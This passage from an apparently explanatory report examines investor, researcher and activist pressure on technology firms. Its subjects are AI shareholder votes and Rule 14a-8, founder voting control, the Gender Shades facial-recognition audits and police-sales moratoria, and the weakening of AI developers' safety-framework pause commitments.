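| Meta | A plan for meeting climate goals as data centres grow | | 6.9 | 22.3 |
| Meta | A report on data protection and AI chatbots | | 6.6 | 21.3 |
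| Amazon | A plan for meeting climate goals as data centres grow | 20.1 | 18.4 | |
| Amazon | An AI advisory council with a focus on workers | | 0.001 | |

Most of the Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), most of the Meta figures from *Meta AGM Results*, and the Amazon figures from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, calculates that average support for AI proposals at these three companies fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026.

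Part of the fall reflects big asset managers' declining support for environmental and social proposals in general. BlackRock, which helped to elect Engine No. 1's directors, voted for 47 per cent of such proposals in the year to mid-2021 and about 4 per cent in the year to mid-2024. ISS STOXX attributes the broader decline to overly prescriptive proposals, better disclosure by companies and investors' fear of a political backlash. The mix of AI proposals has also changed. In 2024 investors voted on misinformation a few months before a presidential election, and by 2026 they were also voting on water and climate.

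Boards nearly always reply that they already disclose enough. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all gave that reason for opposing the climate proposals in 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Outside investors will vote against management, at least on their own rights. Excluding founder-class shares, about 96 per cent of votes at Alphabet and 85 per cent at Meta supported proposals for one vote per share. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore find that investors prefer AI proposals that bear on a company's operations. Proposals on water, energy, climate commitments or data averaged between 10 and 22 per cent support, while those seeking new oversight bodies or broad policies for responsible AI got between 0 and 4 per cent.

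Hardly any of these proposals concern the matters in a developer's safety framework. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) lists the topics investors raised over four years, including child safety, bias, jobs, copyright, surveillance and weapons. The list doesn't include testing new models for dangerous capabilities or pause commitments. We can therefore infer little from the low votes about how investors would respond to a proposal that, for example, Alphabet publish an outside audit of its safety tests. It would resemble the proposals for reports that investors have sometimes supported, but also the governance proposals that they have mostly rejected.

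On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page listed new proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, wants each company to disclose how much revenue its AI products earn and how much they would need to earn to justify the spending. The page also notes that the frontier labs themselves acknowledge possibly existential risks, but the proposals do not cover those risks. If the companies found that returns were poor, they might slow down, but they might also cut spending that brings in no revenue, which could include safety research.

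### The 2026 campaign at Alphabet

The best-organised AI campaign of 2026 was about how governments use Google's cloud and AI services. Zevin Asset Management led more than 40 investors who together managed $1.15 trillion. They asked for a report on whether gaps in Alphabet's policies could lead to governments using its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting, and on how to reduce that risk. Their example was Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government.

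The investors wrote to Alphabet in April asking for a meeting. The day before the vote, Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that Norway's sovereign wealth fund would vote for the proposal, against the board's advice. One of the investors also told Nolan that students were pledging not to work for Alphabet, which made the contract a risk to recruitment. The proposal, number 11 on the ballot, got 6 per cent of the vote.

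The investors manage $1.15 trillion in total and held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet, or 0.05 per cent of a company worth $4.4 trillion. That is still more than twice the fraction of Exxon that Engine No. 1 owned, so the size of the stake does not explain the different results. Neither Alphabet's founders nor most of the other large investors supported the proposal.

Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but the support from other investors can be estimated. Let F be the votes in favour, V all the votes cast and B the votes attached to Class B, the founders' and insiders' shares. If every Class B share voted against the proposal, the support among the rest was

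F / (V − B).

For Proposal 11, outside support works out at 744 / (12,370 − 8,358) in millions of votes, or 18.5 per cent, assuming that all Class B holders voted and none voted yes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this assumption conservative, but it gives the highest possible figure. If some Class B holders voted yes, fewer of the 744 million votes came from outsiders. If some did not vote, outsiders cast more of the opposing votes. At least four in five outside votes were therefore against the proposal or abstentions, even though Norway's fund voted for it.

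Alphabet's board has made one change that resembles what an AI proposal requested. In October 2025 it created a risk and compliance committee, which it cited when it opposed writing AI oversight into the audit committee's charter. The board probably created the committee because Alphabet had agreed to do so months earlier, to settle a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing the company to antitrust penalties. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead credits the charter proposal with having moved the company before the vote. The lawsuit was also a form of shareholder pressure, but it went through a court and did not concern AI.

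### Rule 14a-8 and the plan to abolish it

American investors can put these questions to a vote because of Rule 14a-8, which the SEC first adopted in 1942. The rule requires a listed company to print an eligible shareholder's proposal of up to 500 words in the materials it sends to all shareholders before the annual meeting. To file a proposal, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of the company's shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. Without the rule, an investor would have to contact the other shareholders at its own expense, as Engine No. 1 did.

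A company may exclude a shareholder proposal for any of thirteen reasons, such as that it concerns ordinary business. If shareholders have voted on much the same proposal twice in the past five years, the company can also exclude it unless it got at least 15 per cent of the vote the last time. This rule matters a good deal at founder-controlled companies because the founders' votes are included in the total. Alphabet's data proposal got 12.3 per cent and then 12.2 per cent, so the company could apparently exclude it in 2027, although more than a third of the votes outside Class B may have favoured it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the proposal meets the threshold, but the paper applies the 15 per cent test only after a third vote rather than a second.

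Until recently, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed, and both the company and the proposal's sponsor usually accepted the answer. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging most of these requests, though they still consider whether a proposal is improper under state law. On other grounds, a company need only state that it has a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff reply that they do not object.

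Marchis-Mouren and Lapore report that companies sought to exclude 26 per cent of proposals in 2026, down from 42 per cent in 2025, probably because an investor who disagrees can now sue without a staff opinion hindering the case. Investors filed six such lawsuits. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) describes one in which a federal court made a company put the proposal to a vote, and several others that ended in settlements.

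Amazon's record shows what can happen when the SEC stops ruling on companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and four of them still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven and none reached the ballot, Glass Lewis reports. Shareholders are also filing fewer proposals. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that filings fell by 40 to 50 per cent, while Marchis-Mouren and Lapore put the fall at about 20 per cent. In their count, however, AI proposals rose from 18 in the first half of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Fifteen of the 24 went to a vote, and filers withdrew five.

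On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed rescinding the rule. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency and that state law and companies' own governing documents should decide the role of shareholder proposals. The SEC also wants to let management cast the votes investors have entrusted to it in more cases than now when a proposal comes up at the meeting but was not in the company's materials. Investors could tick a box to prevent this.

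Critics of the rule have also long objected on practical grounds that someone with $2,000 of stock can make a company spend time and money answering a question most of its owners don't care about. They add that groups on both the left and the right use the rule to bring political disputes into annual meetings. The AI companies' results give these objections some support. In 2026, Alphabet's shareholders gave two of the ten proposals about 0.2 per cent of the vote each.

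The rule's defenders reply that a proposal that gets few votes costs little, and that the rule is the only affordable way for a small investor to put a question to all the other shareholders. On the legal point, they can cite a federal appeals court that enforced an early version of the rule against Transamerica in 1947, and Congress has left the rule in place ever since. They also warn that investors who lose the right to submit proposals will vote against directors or sue. By late September, the SEC's comment file already held letters from Trillium Asset Management, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, all of which organise or file shareholder proposals.

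The SEC gave the public 60 days from formal publication to comment. Until it adopts a final rule, Rule 14a-8 remains in force, and SOC used it for its 2027 proposals. If the SEC rescinds the rule, investors could lose shareholder proposals, which are cheap and have mostly produced disclosure. They would keep contested elections, the expensive method that worked at Exxon, because those have their own rules. At several AI companies, however, that method can't work because the founders would win any contested election.

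### Who holds the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 53 per cent of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent at Meta. The founders own less than a fifth of each company's economic value, but their special shares carry ten votes apiece. A fund like Engine No. 1 could persuade every other shareholder at Meta and still not win a board seat. Microsoft and Amazon have no such shares, so winning a seat there is at least possible.

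Anthropic has gone further than either. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 with five classes of common stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed before the sale, sets out who votes on what:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9 per cent of the vote in total |
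| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Class F is a single share with no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their wealth and keep a majority of the general vote, whereas Page and Brin would lose control of Alphabet if they sold enough of their special shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity in the company.

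The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to give some control to people with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). It has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The four trustees in office are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones.

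An outside shareholder therefore has no say over the trustees and can't outvote the founders on the rest of the board. The prospectus warns Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Even if all Class A shares voted the same way, they would lose 50.1% to 49.9%. The co-founders also own many Class A shares, so the public holds less than 49.9% of the vote.

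The exceptions are narrow. If the co-founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and outside investors could then decide the outcome. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three co-founders at the company, and Class A would then elect the three directors. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, also gives a class of stock its own vote on charter changes that would specifically harm it.

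Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. In a listed company of this kind, investors who together hold $2 million of stock can ask a court to enforce that duty. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it. But it would let investors challenge a safety decision that they have no vote on.

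Employees may have more influence than public investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He doubts that the trust will do much for safety, describing it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although the trust's purpose is to keep Anthropic to its mission, not to run the company's tests.

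Investors probably had more influence before the listing, when Anthropic needed their money. In October SOC urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley to postpone the sale, and in November it told pension funds to be cautious. The sale went ahead, and Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private sale of non-voting Class N shares to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies. Anthropic has also signed roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, so it may well have to raise more. Lenders and new investors could then set conditions, though nobody has shown that any of them wants safety conditions.

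Rule 14a-8 requires shareholders to hold their shares for a year before filing a proposal, so anyone who bought Anthropic shares in the listing must wait until November 2027. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

OpenAI has no public shareholders yet, but it is planning a listing. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public a few months later with Musk holding most of the votes. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas. Since 2025, the state has let listed companies based there accept proposals only from investors who hold at least $1 million or 3 per cent of the voting shares and who solicit the holders of two-thirds of the votes. If the SEC leaves shareholder proposals to the states, rules like this will determine who can put a proposal about xAI's safety practices to SpaceX's shareholders.

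## Facial recognition: published error rates and the halt in police sales

In 2018 two researchers published unsolicited tests of facial recognition software from three named companies. All three released better software within seven months of hearing about the results, and civil liberties groups used the findings in a campaign against selling the technology to the police.

### The Gender Shades audit

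In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The products came from IBM, the Chinese company Megvii (which sells its software as Face++) and Microsoft, where Gebru worked. All three companies let outside developers use the software over the internet, so the researchers could test it as ordinary customers, without the companies' help.

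In a benchmark the US government released in 2015, 59 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned men and only 4 per cent were darker-skinned women. The researchers needed more suitable photographs, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which have many women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker.

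Every company's error rate was below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8 per cent at Microsoft, 34.5 per cent at Face++ and 34.7 per cent at IBM.

A single average hides most of this gap. IBM's overall error rate was 12.1 per cent, which is the average of its rates for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men, weighted by each group's share of the photographs:

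0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1.

The same four rates would average only about 5 per cent if weighted by the mix of faces in the government benchmark. A company that tested its software only on that benchmark had little reason to look for a problem.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. Error rates were still 24 to 36 per cent for darker-skinned women and below 2 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

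### The companies the audit did not name

The researchers sent the three companies their results in December 2017, without naming any company in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice. Microsoft and Face++ took a little over six months.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, a small facial recognition company. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, in per cent.

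| Company | In the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | −19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 | −17.7 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 | unknown |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 | unknown |

The evidence here is better than for most campaigns, including the one over Home Depot's lumber, because outsiders measured the same fault in the same way before and after the pressure began. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, should have improved too, but their error rates in 2018 were about as high as the named companies' had been a year earlier.

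The weak point is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have started out worse and improved just as much. That is hard to believe of Amazon, which would have had to start with an error rate of about 51 per cent, worse than chance, to match Microsoft's improvement. It is easier to believe of Kairos, which would have started at about 42 per cent. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name.

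Amazon's later results support the idea that naming a company in an audit prompts it to improve. Amazon released an update after the second audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020) later tested several companies' systems on photographs of celebrities and found that the gap in gender errors between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. The gap was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither audit had covered.

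### What a public audit can miss

*Saving Face* also tested how well the software guessed people's ages, which the earlier audits had not measured. The gap was about 29 percentage points at both Microsoft and Amazon. The companies had apparently fixed the fault that outsiders had published but not the similar one in age estimates.

Amazon objected to the second audit because guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police want the software to do. The objection was fair, but in 2019 the US government's standards institute, NIST, tested 189 algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African American and Asian faces than for white ones. The fault that Buolamwini and Gebru had found was therefore not confined to guessing gender, and fixing it for that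 task did not fix it for face matching.

Companies can also choose a method of measurement that gives a lower error rate. IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.5 per cent of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. A customer who also received results below that threshold would have seen many more mistakes.

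Outsiders can use this method on any product they can buy, although this may break its terms of service. They test one product on one task, unlike the groups that grade a whole company's safety practices. Many researchers have since copied the approach, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of such audits. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) applies it to image generators from Google and OpenAI. *Two-Face* (2021) argues for repeating audits regularly, since studies done at different times have found different results for the same products.

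### Two years of refusals, then three days in June

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that Amazon was marketing its facial recognition service, Rekognition, to police departments. That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with police mug shots, and the software wrongly matched 28 members (Fortune, 2020). Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software's confidence level too low for police work.

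According to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties blog, 70 organisations, hundreds of thousands of petition signers and some of Amazon's shareholders asked the company to stop selling the service to governments. Amazon employees also objected to the sales, as Google employees had objected to a military contract that spring. A letter from the shareholders cited *Gender Shades*. In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition that the SEC's staff had refused to let the company exclude. A ban on sales to governments got 2.4 per cent of the vote and a request for an independent study of the risks got 27.5 per cent, and Amazon continued the sales.

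On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police violence spread across the country. On 8 June IBM told members of Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. It would also stop developing and researching the technology, according to *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020). Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its technology, with exceptions for groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights".

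Something similar happened in Bangladesh, where brands signed the unions' safety agreement only after Rana Plaza collapsed. Amazon had refused for two years to stop selling facial recognition to police, then partly agreed 16 days after Floyd's death, so the protests were clearly the main reason it changed course. But the protesters were marching against police violence rather than software, and without the earlier campaign Amazon would probably have responded in some other way.

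### Why agreeing was cheap

The three companies were likely to concede under Baron and Diermeier's rule, because they gave up very little. Smith said Microsoft was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). IBM reportedly earned little from its software. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for Rekognition. The same pressure would have been much less likely to work against a product that earned Amazon billions.

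Fixing the error rates had also required little sacrifice from the companies. They seem to have done it mainly by training on more varied photographs, which improved the products overall. At the three named companies, the error rate across all faces fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. But some of the burden fell on other people, as IBM built a more diverse set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included.

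The companies may also have expected a law. On the day of IBM's letter, Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have stopped federal police from running real-time facial recognition on body-camera footage, as BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reports. Amazon explained the length of its pause by writing that "Congress appears ready to take on this challenge". San Francisco and several other cities had already banned their own departments from using the technology. A national law would also have helped Amazon and Microsoft by binding competitors that were still selling to the police.

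The bill never became law, yet in May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely. This suggests that the threat of legislation was not its only motive. Amazon gave no explanation, but it had almost nothing to lose by keeping the moratorium, and resuming sales would have restarted the campaign.

### The promises in 2026

Amazon's moratorium is still in force, but it is narrower than first announced. The announcement covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" and exempted only rescue groups. As of May 2026, the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, bar police departments only from using the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. The narrower wording dates from 26 June 2020 at the latest, according to archived copies that a Computer Weekly reporter checked for *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*.

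The wording matters because the FBI uses Rekognition. A US Justice Department list published by early 2024 includes an FBI project that searches images for weapons, explosives and nudity. Amazon said nothing on the list showed a breach, but did not answer directly when Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covers federal agencies. Its terms set conditions, such as a public notice, for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests Amazon expects some to do so. In Britain, a former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to the police, and Amazon denies breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

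Outsiders can't check any of this the way Raji and Buolamwini checked the error rates, because only Amazon's customers, and possibly Amazon, know who runs which searches. In November 2026 the Guardian reported on leaked documents indicating that an Israeli military unit had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in 2024. AWS replied that it cannot see what its customers do with its services (Bureau of AI, *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*). The moratorium did not apply because it covered sales to police, not to the military. A group of Amazon workers has started a petition to end such sales (Saunders 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate*).

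Microsoft has kept its promise in writing and in some ways gone further. Anyone who sets up its face service must agree that it will not be used by or for a US police department. Microsoft also forbids police anywhere in the world to use live facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. It still allows some law enforcement uses, such as identifying a suspect already under arrest, where the courts are independent and the authorities have approved the use. In 2022, four years after improving its gender classifier in response to the audit, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the classifier from general use and keep it only for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. It reasoned that customers could use even accurate guesses about gender to discriminate.

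Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft is waiting for. In September 2026, its members were again proposing a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission for biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

IBM's letter had ruled out "general purpose" software, which left it room to build a system for a particular client. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million British government contract for a biometrics platform that would include facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitments because the system would not be used for mass surveillance.

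### The vendors that kept selling

Smith said in June 2020 that the three companies' decisions would achieve less if others did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. The firms that supplied most American police departments, including NEC, Idemia, Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, did not follow. Police were a main market for these four. Clearview AI, which had built its database by copying billions of photographs from websites, told the BBC in 2023 that it had run nearly a million searches for US police.

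Five months before the three announcements, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a facial recognition search picked out his driving licence photograph. The search ran on software from DataWorks Plus, with algorithms from NEC and Rank One, so the arrest could have happened in the same way even if IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had made their promises a year earlier.

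Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police have continued to use the technology since then and that it is still causing harm. Campaigners now often address police forces directly. In August 2026 the foundation and seven other groups asked Nottinghamshire Police in England to drop its plan for live facial recognition, according to *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police* (Collings, 2026).

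## AI safety frameworks: public pledges, scorecards and the retreat from pausing

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM earned little from facial recognition when they limited their sales of it. But a frontier developer that promises to pause puts its main product at risk. Several developers made that promise between 2023 and 2025, when no law required it, and by mid-2026 four of the largest had weakened or withdrawn it.

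### What the developers promised

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that Anthropic would need before its models reached a given level of capability. If the models got there first, Anthropic would stop training and releasing them until the safeguards were ready. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, so a nonprofit influenced the first framework by giving advice, without a campaign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

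The companies promised less to the White House, and none of it involved pausing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed its list of eight commitments in July 2023, and eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, signed that September. They agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can do, and fund research on the risks and benefits of AI. The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that never caught up with the leader had promised very little. The September text instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

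In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a conditional promise to pause. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the companies were expected to manage severe risks, make themselves accountable for doing so and be open with outsiders about how. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments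 but could not enforce them.

### Checking the promises from outside

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The 16 were the original 15 signatories and Apple, which signed in 2024. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero, so the scores reflect disclosure more than security. But it is hard to campaign on a promise that outsiders can't check, as the egg campaigners found with food manufacturers.

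The Midas Project, a small American watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories in an online tracker when their deadline passed in February 2025. It reported that most of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline, but Mistral had published none. xAI had published a draft and said it would finish within three months. When xAI missed that date too, The Midas Project drew attention to it. xAI published the final version in August 2025. The tracker was most useful against xAI, because The Midas Project could point to a date the company had set for itself.

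### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute gathers public documents and surveys each company about matters it can't see from outside, such as whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area, and the institute averages their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

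The grades use the American scale, on which a C is worth 2.0 and a B 3.0. Anthropic's six grades in July 2026 were C+, B−, B−, D+, B and B+, which gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 ≈ 2.6.

The published score is 2.66, a C+, so it is close to a simple average of the six areas. The D+ was for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable systems. A company can therefore rank first overall even when the experts give a low grade to its plans for the danger that most worries the institute.

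| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba | | | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | | F | D | F |
| Mistral | | | | F |

The leading companies' grades have improved since 2024, but nearly all of the gain came before the end of 2025. In the latest edition only Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The first edition used 42 indicators, and the institute has since changed them, so small changes in grades mean little.

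Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees the survey as a sign of influence. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he told Axios that there was little or no interest in it at first and that more than half of the companies now take part. But the number has not grown lately. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine answered for July 2026. Meta, the one American company that had not answered before, did so this time, and xAI stopped. Meta's grade then rose and xAI's fell. Companies that answer the survey give the experts more to credit, so both changes may partly reflect disclosure rather than behavior.

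Tegmark also points to actual changes, such as Google becoming more open about its whistleblower policy. This is weaker evidence than the improvement in facial recognition software after *Gender Shades*, because the index covers nearly every frontier developer, leaving few similar companies for comparison. California was also writing whistleblower protections for AI employees into law that year.

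Critics can fairly say that the index's publisher is not neutral. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it gathered signatures against building superintelligence. Axios notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. This is a good reason to treat the letter grades as the opinion of one side, but it doesn't affect facts that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework.

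Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in whatever controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is partly right, because a developer that releases its weights cannot monitor how people use them and so will do badly on any indicator that rewards monitoring. But Mistral could still publish a framework listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for before releasing a model, as it promised in Seoul.

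Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The index's reviewers criticised this change more than any other and asked Anthropic to restore the commitment. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic still received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−, and kept its overall grade. One broken commitment makes little difference to an average of 37 indicators, and Anthropic remained ahead of its rivals.

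### Google's late report

Critics faulted Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available, although anyone could already use it. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a fuller one later in April.

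PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, argued that Google had broken its Seoul commitments. The group held a mock trial of the company outside Google DeepMind's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter it had organised. Google, which had published the missing document before the protest, replied that it was meeting its commitments.

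When Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, that November, it published the card at once. The complaints may have helped, since the delay had embarrassed the company and publishing on time takes almost no effort. But in September California had passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish such a report when they release a new frontier model. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so Google would have had to start publishing on time within weeks anyway.

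### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI mostly wants governments to agree on an international pause, and it protests at company offices to win public attention. Stop AI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on building AI that surpasses people, and its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Police arrested several of them, and OpenAI did not change its plans.

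In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. He went without food for about a month. Two other men went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, asked only that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. All three men ended their strikes without a commitment from either company.

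Trazzi's demand was easy to meet by Baron and Diermeier's rule, because Google DeepMind would have had to stop only if its rivals did, but the strikers could do the company very little harm. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. But nothing links the remark to the strike, and other people in the industry had begun to say similar things. The protesters' clearest gain was publicity for the idea of a conditional pause.

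### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

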